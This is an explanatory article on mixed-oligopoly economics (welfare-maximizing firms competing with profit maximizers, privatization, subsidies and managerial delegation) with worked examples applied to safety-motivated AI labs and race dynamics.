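# Mixed oligopoly: welfare-maximizing firms in competition with profit maximizers, and what the models say about safety-motivated AI labs

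## What a mixed oligopoly is and why AI labs raise the question

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few sellers whose objectives differ. Typically one seller, often a state-owned company, tries to maximize social welfare while its rivals try to maximize profit. Examples are a state bank lending alongside a few commercial banks and a public hospital in a city with private hospitals. With two sellers, the market is called a mixed duopoly. Economists have studied such markets since the 1960s, mostly to learn whether a government can improve an industry by running one firm in it and leaving the rest alone. The theory has a new use in AI, where some leading companies say their purpose is to make the technology safe but compete with ordinary commercial rivals.

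Economists call the welfare maximizer the public firm. The name is a little misleading, because the models depend on the firm's objective, not its ownership. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a short survey of the field, defines a public firm as one that aims to maximize some notion of social welfare. A private company that truly pursued welfare would behave the same way. Many firms fall between maximizing welfare and maximizing profit, and economists describe them with a welfare weight, θ (theta). The firm maximizes θ times welfare plus (1 − θ) times its own profit, so a weight of 1 makes it fully public and a weight of 0 makes it fully private.

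### Quantities, best responses and welfare

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the price. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gave the classic account in 1838, using the example of two owners of mineral springs. Suppose that each bottle costs 10 cents to fill, and that the price in cents is 100 minus the number of thousands of bottles the two owners together sell each day. Each owner decides how many bottles to sell, and the total determines the price. This is called competition in quantities, or Cournot competition.

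An owner's best response is the quantity that best serves that owner's objective, given what the rival sells. For an owner who wants profit, it is (90 − q)/2 thousand bottles, where q is the rival's quantity in thousands. If the rival sells 50,000, the best response is 20,000. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If both owners want profit, in equilibrium each sells 30,000 bottles at 40 cents and makes $9,000 a day.

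Quantities in this example are strategic substitutes because the more one owner sells, the less the other wants to sell. Prices are usually strategic complements. When one petrol station raises its price, the station across the road can profitably raise its own. Research speed can be either. It is a complement for a lab that speeds up when its rival does, and a substitute for one that gives up once it falls behind. Much of the argument about AI labs depends on which case applies to them.

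Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid 90 cents for a bottle and gets it for 40 gains 50 cents. Over all 60,000 bottles, buyers gain $18,000 a day. Welfare, in the standard models, is consumer surplus plus the profits of all the firms, which is $36,000 a day here.

### Two market failures

The largest possible combined gain to buyers and owners in this market is $40,500 a day, which requires selling 90,000 bottles at 10 cents each, the cost of filling one. The two owners stop at 60,000 because selling another bottle lowers the price of all the others. An owner counts this as a loss, although the money only passes to the buyers. Sellers with market power therefore produce too little. A public firm also counts the buyers' gain, so it keeps selling until the price falls to its own cost of producing one more bottle.

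The other failure concerns research, on which firms may spend too much or too little. In a research race, the first firm to innovate takes all or most of the reward. Poyago-Theotoky explains that when patents or secrecy keep knowledge inside the firm, companies tend to overspend as they try to get ahead of one another. When knowledge leaks to rivals who have not paid for it (a spillover), each company has less reason to spend, and total spending is too low. A firm that cared about everyone's gains would spend less in the first case and more in the second. Whether a welfare-minded laboratory should speed up or slow down therefore depends on whether the industry is overspending or underspending.

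### From one article to a field

Merrill and Schneider (1966), in *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries*, began the study of mixed oligopoly by analyzing a government firm's entry, pricing and size. They saw such a firm as a middle course between nationalizing an industry and policing it through regulation and antitrust law. Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, found virtually no other economic analysis of the problem. They treated the public firm as a tool for the "internal regulation" of an industry, and gave a reason to prefer it to an outside regulator when information is poor. Because a public firm makes the product itself, it knows its own costs and has some idea of its rivals' costs, whereas an agency must rely on what the companies tell it or spend money to find out. Harris and Wiens also argued that antitrust law does little to stop sellers from holding back output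 without colluding.

By the end of the 1980s there were enough models for De Fraja and Delbono to survey them in *Game Theoretic Models of Mixed Oligopoly* (1990). The survey covers only markets where public and private firms compete on an equal basis and use only market instruments, so the public firm can choose what to sell but cannot tax its rivals or give them orders. A year earlier, they had published what became the standard model, in which privatizing the public firm raises welfare if it has enough private rivals. Later work spread from output and prices to hospitals, schools, pollution and the motivation of managers. Poyago-Theotoky calls the field mature but concedes that it has no general theory, and finds no clear consensus on whether public firms are a better way to regulate a market.

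Markets of this kind are common. De Donder's survey *L'entreprise publique en concurrence* (2005) lists energy, telecommunications, transport, banking, insurance and broadcasting in the European Union, and hospitals, the post and education in the United States. According to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024*, states own or control 126 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000. China accounts for 86 of the 126.

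The World Bank's *The Business of the State* uses a broader definition, which includes any firm in which a public body holds at least a 10 percent stake. It identifies about 76,000 such firms in 91 countries, with revenues equal to 17 percent of GDP on average. Most are probably not in mixed oligopolies. Almost 70 percent operate in markets that the World Bank classes as competitive, such as food and clothing manufacture, which often have too many sellers for the theory to apply. Only about one in eight operate in partially contestable markets, such as aviation and banking, which fit the models better.

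### AI labs as public firms

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders started the company because they thought AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a public purpose. Both now sell AI systems in a market with a handful of serious competitors, including Google. A safety-motivated lab is an AI developer that says it puts weight on reducing catastrophic risk as well as on profit.

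The case for a safety-motivated lab rests on a market failure that the classic output models leave out. If faster development raises the chance of a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab, and a profit-maximizing lab ignores that harm. This uncounted part of the risk is the hazard externality. The closest parallel in the older literature is pollution.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the name *Pacing the frontier* to a proposal to slow the development of AI capabilities while safety research catches up. An obvious obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem with two profit-maximizing firms that choose their speed of development. The mixed-oligopoly question is how the outcome changes when one of the firms does not maximize profit.

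A safety-motivated lab still differs from the textbook public firm. It may care a great deal about preventing catastrophe and hardly at all about keeping subscription prices low, so results that depend on consumer surplus may not apply to it. Harris and Wiens's point about information applies more easily, since a lab that builds advanced systems learns firsthand what safety work costs and where it fails.

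The lab's true objective is also hard to observe. Governments are often vague about what they want from their companies, and the OECD found that only 52 percent of jurisdictions state explicit reasons for owning them. An AI lab writes its own mission statement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, urges employees and job applicants to treat Anthropic as a normal lab racing on capabilities. In the models' terms, the critic thinks the company's welfare weight is close to zero. If that is right, the theory of ordinary oligopoly applies.

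### Discipline, crowding out and higher total effort

Suppose a public firm takes over one of the two springs, and that it is less efficient than the old owner, spending 20 cents on each bottle. It sells until the price falls to 20 cents. In the new equilibrium, it sells 70,000 bottles a day and the private owner sells 10,000.

The price has dropped from 40 cents towards its ideal level of 10. This is an example of discipline, in which the public firm's presence moves the market outcome, or its rivals' conduct, towards the social optimum. The private owner has cut sales by two thirds, which is an example of crowding out, in which private rivals produce less, research less or leave because the public firm is active. Total sales have risen from 60,000 bottles to 80,000, which corresponds to higher total effort in a research race. But welfare has fallen from $36,000 to $33,000, because most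 of the bottles now come from the costlier spring.

Among AI labs, discipline would mean that other labs test more carefully, disclose more or slow down because a safety-motivated lab has set a standard that customers, staff or governments come to expect of every lab.

Crowding out is harder to judge. In an ordinary market it is often harmful, and public firms may be especially prone to it. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* finds that an enterprise less focused on profit may have stronger incentives than a private firm to price below cost, raise its rivals' costs and keep newcomers out. But an AI lab that drew customers and researchers away from a reckless competitor would lower the risk, though it would do harm if it drew them away from a more careful one.

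A public firm is meant to raise output when sellers produce too little, but in a hazardous race, more total effort can itself be the danger. A well-funded new lab can speed up the others even if it is the most careful lab. Anthropic has faced this worry for years. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum post, presented the company's strategy. One reader who replied sympathized with much of it but traced the most important disagreements to how likely the plan was to "accelerate race dynamics" and how bad that would be.

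### What models, experiments, field studies and cases can show

One consistent model in which a welfare-minded lab speeds up a race is enough to refute the claim that such a lab must always slow it down. But no model can establish that a real market meets its assumptions, and the usual assumptions in this literature are strong. De Donder points out that most models fix the number of firms, give every firm complete information about demand and all firms' costs, and ignore any government aim to redistribute income. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) adds that existing work overwhelmingly relies on Nash equilibrium, which assumes fully rational firms with unlimited resources to calculate it. The assumption of complete information looks especially doubtful for AI, since labs guard their results and plans.

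In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier actions, and those who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Causes are easier to isolate in an experiment than in a real industry because the experimenter sets the rules, but the participants were not companies with boards and investors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a similar reservation about both the models and the experiments on AI races, and notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all keep competition from reducing safety.

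A field study shows what happened in one real market, but it usually has trouble establishing cause. The World Bank reports that young firms are scarcer, or account for less activity, where the state has a greater presence. The state may well be crowding them out, but governments may also be buying into industries that newcomers were already avoiding. The OECD notes, for example, that various governments took stakes in distressed carmakers, financial institutions and aviation companies during recent crises. Studies can also reach opposite findings. Poyago-Theotoky recounts that one influential study linked state ownership of banks to slower economic growth, while a later one, using data for 1995 to 2007, linked it to faster long-run growth.

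If a company adopts a rival's safety rule and cites the rival's example in its own records as the reason, the case shows that discipline can occur. Such cases don't show how often it occurs, because writers pick cases that interest them and companies choose much of what they disclose. Nobody can observe the AI industry of the 2020s without Anthropic, so any judgment about whether the company sped up the race also depends on a guess about what its founders, investors and customers would otherwise have done.

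## Models of output: when a public firm helps and when it does harm

In the simplest model of a mixed oligopoly, the public firm ends up with the whole market. Suppose there are two mineral springs, one with a public owner and one with a private owner, and each owner can fill a bottle at a cost of 10 cents. The public owner sells until the price falls to 10 cents, which happens when the two springs together sell 90,000 bottles a day. If the private owner sells q thousand bottles, the public owner sells the other 90 − q thousand. But the private owner makes the most profit by selling half of what the public owner leaves of the 90,000, which is q/2 thousand. q can equal q/2 only if q is zero, so in equilibrium the public owner sells all 90,000 bottles.

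Poyago-Theotoky gives a more general version of the argument. When the price equals cost, a private firm earns nothing on what it sells. Selling slightly less would raise the price above cost and earn the firm some profit, so no positive quantity can be its best response. This holds for any number of private firms. If each firm also has a small fixed cost, only a single public firm survives.

The outcome is ideal for buyers and owners together, since it yields the full $40,500 a day that the springs can produce. Economists call it a paradox because public banks and hospitals do have private competitors, and a theory in which those competitors disappear cannot explain how the two affect each other. Most models avoid the problem by making the public firm less efficient or by assuming that each additional unit costs a firm more to produce than the last.

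### A less efficient public firm

Let the price be a − Q, where Q is total output and a measures the size of the market. The private firm produces at no cost and the public firm at a cost of c per unit. The public firm sells until the price equals c. With no costs, the private firm does best by selling a quantity equal to the price, so it sells c units. The public firm supplies the rest, a − 2c, and breaks even. The private firm earns c on each unit, for a total profit of c².

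All of the private firm's profit comes from the public firm's inefficiency. In the springs example where the public owner is less efficient, c is the 10-cent gap between the owners' costs, and the private owner makes $1,000 a day, down from $9,000 when both owners sought profit.

Whether the public firm helps depends on what its costs would be under private ownership. The public owner lowered welfare to $33,000 a day in that example only because a private owner could run the same spring at 10 cents a bottle. If a private buyer would also have to spend 20 cents, welfare without the public owner would be only about $32,600, so selling the spring would make things slightly worse. Even if a private buyer could eliminate the public owner's cost disadvantage, public ownership would still be better as long as that disadvantage was below about 5.5 cents a bottle. Poyago-Theotoky traces this trade-off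 between cheaper production and a lower price to a 1991 model by De Fraja.

A lab that tests its systems longer than its rivals do would look like the less efficient firm in this model. But part of its extra cost pays for safety, which the standard measure of welfare does not count.

### Are public firms really less efficient?

The evidence on costs is mixed. *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets?* (Sanchez-Navarro, 2024) compares private companies with companies at least 10 percent owned by the state, using data from 16 European countries for 2011 to 2020. The state-linked companies had lower labor productivity, profitability and returns on investment. The gaps in profitability and returns were wider in fully competitive sectors. Companies with both state and private owners did better than those the state owned outright.

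A public firm can look worse on these measures partly because it is serving its purpose. In the cost-gap model, the public firm earns no profit because it sells at cost, and it would still earn none if it became more efficient. Sanchez-Navarro measures labor productivity as revenue per worker, which falls when a firm charges less for the same work. State-linked companies also kept more jobs during the pandemic in 2020, which looks inefficient in the accounts but may be what the government wanted. In reviewing earlier research, Sanchez-Navarro found growing agreement that state ownership affects performance, but no consensus on whether it helps or hurts.

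How well a public firm performs may depend on its government. In *Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (2019), Baum, Hackney and colleagues studied firms in 88 countries and found that private firms generally perform better. But where corruption was low, state-owned firms did as well as private ones in mining, electricity and gas, water, and transport. Countries with little corruption differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that corruption alone causes the gap. It is still evidence that inefficiency is not a fixed trait of public firms.

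The opposite assumption also has theoretical support. Poyago-Theotoky describes a 1993 model by De Fraja in which the public firm can be more efficient than the private one, because a government that cares about buyers as well as profit gains more from any cut in costs and so has more reason to press managers to make cuts.

*A Mixed Oligopoly Where Private Firms Survive Welfare Maximisation* (2006) argues that neither standard fix is needed. It keeps private firms in the market by defining welfare as the product of the parties' payoffs instead of their sum. The product is small when any one payoff is small, so a public firm that maximizes it has a reason to leave its rivals some profit.

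### Rising costs and the number of rivals

The most influential model, from De Fraja and Delbono's *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (1989), has one public firm and n private ones. The price is again a − Q. All the firms are equally efficient, and each pays a fixed cost f plus (k/2)q² to make q units. One more unit therefore costs about kq, which rises as the firm makes more.

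The public firm, whose output is q₀, sells until the price equals the cost of its last unit:

a − Q = kq₀

A private firm, whose output is q₁, stops earlier, because selling another unit also lowers the price of the q₁ units it already sells:

a − Q = (1 + k)q₁

Both right-hand sides equal the price, so q₁ = kq₀/(1 + k). Total output is q₀ + nq₁. Putting both into the public firm's condition and solving gives

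q₀ = a(1 + k) / ((1 + k)² + nk)

q₁ = ak / ((1 + k)² + nk)

If the public firm switched to maximizing profit, all n + 1 firms would be alike and each would make a/(2 + k + n) units.

With a = 100, k = 1 and one private rival, the public firm makes 40 units, the private firm makes 20, and the price is 40. If both firms maximized profit, each would make 25 units and the price would be 50. Welfare before fixed costs is 3,200 in the first case and 3,125 in the second. Fixed costs don't affect the comparison because both cases have two firms. The table extends the example to more rivals.

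| Private rivals | Public firm's output | Each private firm's output | Each firm's output if all want profit | Welfare with public firm | Welfare if all want profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 20 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
| 4 | 25 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 4,063 | 4,082 |

The public firm raises welfare when it has one or two private rivals and lowers welfare when it has three or more. De Fraja and Delbono concluded from this that in a market with enough firms, a public firm that wants to maximize welfare should act like a profit maximizer.

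The harm comes from how the firms divide production. Any given output costs least when every firm's last unit costs the same. With one rival, the public firm's last unit costs 40 and the private firm's costs 20, so moving some production to the private firm would save money. Making 60 units this way costs 1,000, while an even split would cost 900. Raising output from 50 units to 60 would be worth 175 if the firms split production evenly. Subtracting the 100 wasted by the uneven split leaves a net gain of 75. With three rivals, competition among the private firms has already brought the price down, so the extra output is worth only 65, which is less than the 77 wasted by the uneven split.

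The cutoff of two rivals is specific to this example. If costs rise much more slowly (k = 0.1), the public firm still helps with three rivals, and if they rise much faster (k = 4), it still helps with five, though barely. The harm is also small. With k = 1, it peaks at about half a percent of welfare, when there are five private rivals, compared with a gain of 2.4 percent when there is only one. So the model is better evidence that a public firm becomes unnecessary in a crowded market than that it does serious harm there.

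The result also requires all firms to choose output at the same time. A public firm that could commit to its output first would never do worse than a profit maximizer in its place, since it could always choose the profit maximizer's quantity.

Buyers gain from the public firm even when welfare falls. With three rivals, buyers gain 329 and the firms together lose 340. If a safety-motivated lab gives buyers' gains little weight, the main benefit in the model disappears.

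The way rivals respond applies more easily to AI labs. In the two-firm example, the private firm makes one more unit for every three the other firm cuts. If AI labs' choices are substitutes in the same way, then when one lab holds back its products to reduce risk, its rivals will undo part of the reduction.

### Competition in prices

Many firms set prices and let customers decide how much to buy, which economists call Bertrand competition. When profit maximizers sell similar but not identical products, this usually leads to lower prices and profits than competition in quantities. Ghosh and Mitra (2008), in *Comparing Bertrand and Cournot Outcomes in the Presence of Public Firms*, found that the presence of a public firm reverses much of this.

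Suppose two firms each spend 10 to make a unit, and the price of each firm's product is 80 minus the firm's own output and minus half its rival's output. If they compete in quantities, the public firm sells at cost, 10, and the private firm charges 30. If they compete in prices, the private firm still charges 30 but the public firm charges 20.

The public firm prices above cost to shift some buyers to its rival. The private product sells for 20 more than it costs to make, so too few people buy it, and each extra sale adds 20 to welfare. When the public firm raises its price slightly above its cost of 10, some buyers switch to the private product. The public firm loses some sales, but society loses almost nothing from them because those buyers valued the product at barely more than its cost. Under quantity competition, the public firm takes its rival's sales as fixed, so it has no such reason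 to price above cost.

In this example the private firm earns a profit of 533 under price competition and 400 under quantity competition. Buyers are worse off under price competition, with a surplus of 2,067 instead of 2,600, but total welfare is higher, at 3,067 instead of 3,000. So a public firm does not do the most good by undercutting its rival as hard as it can. The example also avoids the paradox of equal costs in a different way. The private firm survives because some customers prefer its product, even though it is no more efficient than the public firm and unit costs do not rise with output.

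Haraguchi and Matsumura (2015), in *Cournot-Bertrand Comparison in a Mixed Oligopoly*, extended the analysis to many private rivals. Price competition always produced higher welfare than quantity competition. With up to four private firms, it also gave each of them more profit. With five or more, quantity competition could be more profitable for them, and with enough private firms it always was, because competition among them came to matter more than the public firm's restraint. Price competition remained more profitable for private firms when the market had as many public firms as private ones, so the profit ranking depends on the private firms' weight in the market.

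Their formulas also imply that, with equal and constant costs, replacing one profit maximizer with a public firm always raises welfare under price competition, however many private rivals there are. Under quantity competition in the same market, it can lower welfare when there are many rivals, as De Fraja and Delbono found in 1989. The results differ because private firms cut their output when the public firm increases its own, which shifts production towards the public firm, but lower their prices when it lowers its price, which brings prices across the market closer to cost.

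The kind of competition therefore matters, and firms may be able to choose it. Haraguchi and Matsumura also let each firm decide whether to commit to a price or a quantity. The public firm always chose a price, and so did a lone private rival. With two or more private rivals, one of them sometimes did better by committing to a quantity, because this made the other private firms compete less aggressively. Basak and Wang (2019), in *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D*, found that price competition also emerges when one public and one private firm invest in research to cut their costs.

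### Firms that think only a few steps ahead

All of these results assume that every firm works out the equilibrium. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* replaces that assumption with level-k reasoning, in which a firm thinks only k steps ahead. A level-0 firm picks a quantity at random. A level-1 firm chooses its best response to a level-0 rival, a level-2 firm to a level-1 rival, and so on. In many experiments, people behave as if they think one or two steps ahead.

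In the model, both firms have the same constant cost, and a limit on the public firm's output keeps the private firm in business. Suppose that a bottle again costs 10 cents to produce at both springs, but that the public owner can fill only 60,000 a day. With full rationality, the public owner sells all 60,000, the private owner sells 15,000 and the price is 25 cents. Welfare is $39,375 a day, compared with $36,000 when both owners maximize profit.

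Suppose the private owner thinks one step ahead, expects the public spring to sell 30,000 bottles, half its capacity, and so sells 30,000. A public owner who thinks two steps ahead foresees this and sells 60,000. Together they sell 90,000 bottles at 10 cents, the best possible outcome, because the private owner underestimated how much the public spring would sell.

In general, welfare is highest when the public firm reasons exactly one step further than its rival. If it reasons less deeply than the rival, welfare is never higher than under full rationality. If it reasons too deeply, it expects the rival to sell less than it will, and the two may produce too much. A public firm therefore needs to know how its rivals think, which it cannot learn from reasoning alone.

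### Subsidies that make ownership irrelevant

A government can correct low output with a public firm, but it can also pay firms to produce more. The economist Mark White showed in 1996 that, with the right payment, it can make no difference whether one of the firms is public. Lin and Matsumura (2017), in *Optimal Privatization and Uniform Subsidy Policies*, call this the privatization neutrality theorem and prove it for a wide range of demand and cost conditions.

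In the two-firm example with a = 100 and k = 1, welfare is highest, at 3,333, when each firm makes 33⅓ units and the price is 33⅓. Without a subsidy, a profit maximizer would make less, because at that output one more unit lowers its revenue on the others by 33⅓. A subsidy of 33⅓ per unit exactly offsets that loss, so the firm makes 33⅓ units. The public firm ignores the subsidy, since it only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, but it also makes 33⅓ units because that is where price equals the cost of its last unit. With the subsidy in place, turning the public firm into a profit maximizer therefore doesn't change output, price or welfare.

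Later work found that the theorem also holds when the public firm moves first, when firms set prices for differentiated products, and when the state owns only part of the public firm. A similar argument may apply to the hazard externality, the risk that a lab's speed imposes on others. If a government could charge every lab for that risk, a commercial lab would have the same reason to slow down as one that cared about the risk, so a lab's motives matter most where no such charge exists.

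The theorem depends on the firms having the same costs. If their costs differ, the more efficient firm should produce more, and a single subsidy rate cannot get two profit maximizers to produce the right quantities. Lin and Matsumura show that the public firm should then maximize welfare alone, whether it is the more or the less efficient firm. Tomaru and Wang (2018), in *Optimal Privatization and Subsidization Policies in a Mixed Duopoly*, consider a case in which privatization narrows the cost gap, and find that the privatized firm produces too much under the optimal subsidy. The theorem also fails when foreigners own part of the private firm, because some of the subsidy then leaves the country.

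Funding the subsidy is also a problem. With two private firms, the subsidy in the example costs taxpayers 2,222 and raises welfare by only 208. The theorem assumes the tax is a harmless transfer, but taxes usually discourage some useful activity. If that damage exceeded about 9 percent of the money raised, paying the full subsidy would be worse than paying none. Matsumura and Tomaru (2013), in *Mixed duopoly, privatization, and subsidization with excess burden of taxation*, found that ownership matters again when taxes do such damage.

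The theorem weakens further when firms choose how much to spend on research as well as how much to produce, the case Lee and Tomaru analyze in *Output and R&D Subsidies in a Mixed Oligopoly*. The government can still reach the best outcome by subsidizing output and taxing research. The right output subsidy doesn't depend on how much of the public firm the state has privatized, but the right research tax does.

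## Models of commitment: how much weight to put on welfare, and who moves first

When a government sells part of a public firm, the firm answers to both the state, which wants welfare, and private shareholders, who want profit. Economists usually model the compromise as a weighted average of welfare and the firm's own profit, with a weight θ between 0 and 1 on welfare. A safety-motivated lab with commercial investors faces a similar compromise.

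In models where firms choose quantities, a government that wants to maximize welfare usually does better by setting θ, the firm's weight on welfare, below 1, because rivals respond to what the firm is trying to achieve. *The Interdependence between Ownership Status and Market Structure* (Fershtman, 1990) analyzes firms that lie between fully public and fully private. *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly* (Matsumura, 1998) shows that the government should hold some but not all of the shares in such a firm, unless full nationalization would leave the public firm with the whole market.

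### Why a lower weight can raise welfare

In the rising-cost example with a = 100, k = 1 and one private rival, a fully public firm makes 40 units and the private firm makes 20, at a price of 40. The public firm's last unit also costs 40 to make, so society loses almost nothing if the firm makes slightly less. The private firm replaces a third of any cut, and each unit it adds is worth about 40 to a buyer but costs only about 20 to make, so each unit the public firm cuts raises welfare by about 6.7 at first.

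Setting θ slightly below 1 causes such a cut. The firm then cares a little about its own profit, so it gives some weight to how an extra unit lowers the price of all its others. The benefit shrinks as the firm cuts further, because the price rises and the firm's marginal cost falls. Each further unit it gives up is therefore worth more relative to what it would have cost to make.

To find the best weight, we compare what the firm wants with what the government wants. Let p be the price, q₀ the hybrid firm's output and q₁ the output of each of n private firms. With k = 1, each private firm makes p/2 units. If the hybrid firm makes one more unit, the private firms together make n/(2 + n) fewer.

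The hybrid firm takes its rivals' output as fixed. One more unit adds p − q₀ to welfare and p − 2q₀ to its own profit, so it stops when

θ(p − q₀) + (1 − θ)(p − 2q₀) = 0, or p − q₀ = (1 − θ)q₀

The government also counts the private units that the extra unit displaces. Each of them is worth p − q₁ more than it costs, which equals q₁. The government therefore wants the hybrid firm to stop when

p − q₀ = nq₁/(2 + n)

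Putting q₁ = p/2 into the government's condition gives q₀ = p(4 + n)/(2(2 + n)). The two conditions then agree only if 1 − θ = n/(4 + n), so the best weight is

θ = 4/(4 + n)

The best welfare weight is 0.8 with one private rival and about 0.29 with ten. Matsumura and Okamura (2009), in *Competition and Privatization Policy*, derived a more general formula. For profit-maximizing rivals, it gives a best weight of (1 + k)²/((1 + k)² + nk). The weight is lowest when k = 1, as in the example, so the example is the case least favorable to a fully public firm. With one rival, the best weight is 0.92 if costs rise slowly (k = 0.1) and 0.86 if they rise quickly (k = 4).

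Averaging a firm's behavior instead of its objectives is an easy mistake. Suppose that each unit costs a constant c and there is one private rival, which makes q₁ units. A fully public firm then makes a − c − q₁ units, and a profit maximizer makes half as many. Poyago-Theotoky averages the two and prints the result as (1 − θ)/2 times a − c − q₁. This must be a slip, since a fully public firm (θ = 1) would then make nothing. The correct average is (1 + θ)/2 times a − c − q₁, but a firm that maximizes the weighted objective makes 1/(2 − θ) times a − c − q₁. At θ = 0.5, averaging gives three quarters of a − c − q₁ and maximizing gives two thirds.

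The table shows welfare in the example, before fixed costs.

| Private rivals | Best weight | Welfare at best weight | Welfare at weight 1 | Welfare at weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3,214 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 3,906 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 4,557 | 4,541 | 4,556 |

With three rivals, welfare is higher if the firm maximizes profit than if it is fully public, as De Fraja and Delbono found, but it is higher still if the firm is a little more than halfway from profit-maximizing to fully public. Putting some weight on welfare always helps in this model. If all the firms maximize profit, they all make the same amount, and the last unit is worth more than it costs by the same margin at every firm. When one firm makes an extra unit, the others together cut back by less than a unit, so society gains.

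Choosing the best weight raises welfare only slightly. With one rival, it adds less than half a percent to the welfare that a fully public firm achieves. The government also doesn't need to choose precisely, since any weight between about 0.55 and 1 does better than 1. With ten rivals, the best weight adds almost nothing to the welfare achieved by maximizing profit.

With one rival, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.8 raises the price from 40 to about 43, which costs buyers 167 and gives the two firms 182. The case for the lower weight therefore depends on counting the firms' profits as much as buyers' gains. It also assumes a fixed number of firms. Poyago-Theotoky reports that full welfare maximization becomes best again when domestic private firms can enter freely.

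The best weight on welfare falls as the number of rivals grows, but rises as they compete more fiercely. Matsumura and Okamura measured fierceness by how much each firm dislikes its rivals' profits. In the example with one private rival, the best weight rises from 0.8 to about 0.93 if each firm's shareholders count every dollar the other firm earns as a loss of 50 cents. A fierce private firm already produces more, so its last unit costs nearly as much as buyers pay for it, and society gains less from shifting production to it. The number of competitors in a market is therefore a poor guide to how much weight one of them should put on welfare. The best weight may be different when three AI labs are intent on beating one another than when they only want to make money.

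In all these cases, more private output would make society better off. Suppose instead that each unit of private output does 30 of harm to outsiders, while the public firm's output is harmless. An extra private unit now makes society worse off by 10. The government should therefore want its firm to produce more than an ordinary welfare maximizer would, to crowd out the private firm, and the best weight rises to about 1.08. The best weight is above 1 whenever the harm exceeds 20 per unit.

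The direction in which an AI lab should commit also depends on how its rivals respond. In the example, the private firm cuts back when the public firm expands. If AI labs instead speed up when their rivals do, a lab that wants the others to slow down should commit to going slower than it would otherwise choose.

### Giving the manager a different objective

A government that cares only about welfare can thus do better with a firm that cares partly about profit. Owners can achieve the same effect through a manager's contract. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which an owner gives the manager an objective different from the owner's own to change what rivals do.

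Ouattara (2016), in *How privatization affects the strategic choice of managerial incentives*, traces the idea to 1980s models of private firms, in which owners who want profit pay their managers partly for sales. Suppose both springs have profit-seeking owners and each bottle costs 10 cents. If only one owner pays a manager this way, that owner gains, because the rival expects the manager to sell aggressively and cuts its own output. But if both owners do it, each spring sells 36,000 bottles a day at 28 cents, and each owner's daily profit falls from $9,000 to $6,480.

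Barros (1995), in *Incentive schemes as strategic variables*, applied the idea to a market with one public and one private firm. Paying the public manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue could raise welfare. In the example with rising costs, suppose the private owner runs the private firm directly and the public manager's pay depends 20 percent on profit and 80 percent on revenue. The manager then makes 35.7 units, the same as a firm with a welfare weight of 0.8. A public manager paid only for profit and revenue can therefore bring about higher welfare than one who simply maximizes welfare.

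Many other objectives have the same effect. In 2002, Mark White considered a government that sets its firm an objective with separate weights on buyers' surplus, the firm's own profit and its rivals' profits. Benassi, Chirco and Scrimitore worked out which combinations are best in *Optimal manipulation rules in a mixed oligopoly* (2014). In the example, a manager who maximizes the firm's profit plus half of buyers' surplus also makes 35.7 units. So does one who maximizes the firm's profit minus four thirds of the private firm's profit.

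As a result, an outsider who saw only this market's prices and quantities could not tell a mostly public-spirited firm from one that mainly wanted to beat its rival. The two would behave differently if demand or costs changed, but the outsider would have to see such a change to tell them apart.

### When an objective works as a commitment

A firm's objective can influence a rival only if four conditions hold. The owner must fix the objective before the rival chooses its output. The rival must be able to see the objective. The owner must be unable to change it, openly or in secret, before both firms have chosen their output. And the person who runs the firm must act on it.

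Once the private firm has committed to its output, the government has an incentive to change the weight. A private firm that sees a weight of 0.8 makes 21.4 units. A government that cares only about welfare would then like its own firm to make 39.3 units instead of 35.7, which would raise welfare from 3,214 to 3,227. It could do this by quietly telling the manager to ignore profit. But a private firm that expected this would make only 20 units, and welfare would return to 3,200.

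If the private firm cannot see the weight at all, it responds to the weight it expects. Changing the actual weight then does not change the firm's response, so the government might as well choose 1.

Selling shares meets these conditions better than writing a memo does. The sale is public, and buying the shares back takes time and money. In Matsumura and Okamura's model, the government sells shares first, and the firms choose their output after seeing how many it has sold. A lab's mission statement is just as public, but it rarely gives a precise weight on welfare, and managers can depart from it without saying so.

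Hiring may be a more convincing way to commit than a contract, because a manager's convictions are harder to change, although rivals may also find them harder to observe. Kopel and Brand (2013) modeled competition between a profit maximizer and a socially concerned firm, in which each can hire a manager who cares only about pay or one who partly shares the firm's goal. Both firms prefer the manager who shares their goal because that manager accepts lower pay, but only the socially concerned firm also gains an advantage over its rival.

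When private rivals can also delegate, the results are less clear. According to Ouattara, White (2001) studied this case with a public firm that has higher costs than its private rivals, and found that only the private firms hired managers, while the public firm stopped producing and merely kept the others in check. Ouattara attributes this result to the contracts the model allows, which reward profit and sales but not welfare. Bárcena-Ruiz (2010), in *Strategic Delegation and Semipublic Firms*, found that both firms hire managers when they are equally efficient and the state owns only part of one of them. Heywood and Ye (2009), in *Delegation in a mixed oligopoly*, showed that a well-designed contract for the public manager raises welfare when there is one private rival, but does not reliably do so when there are several.

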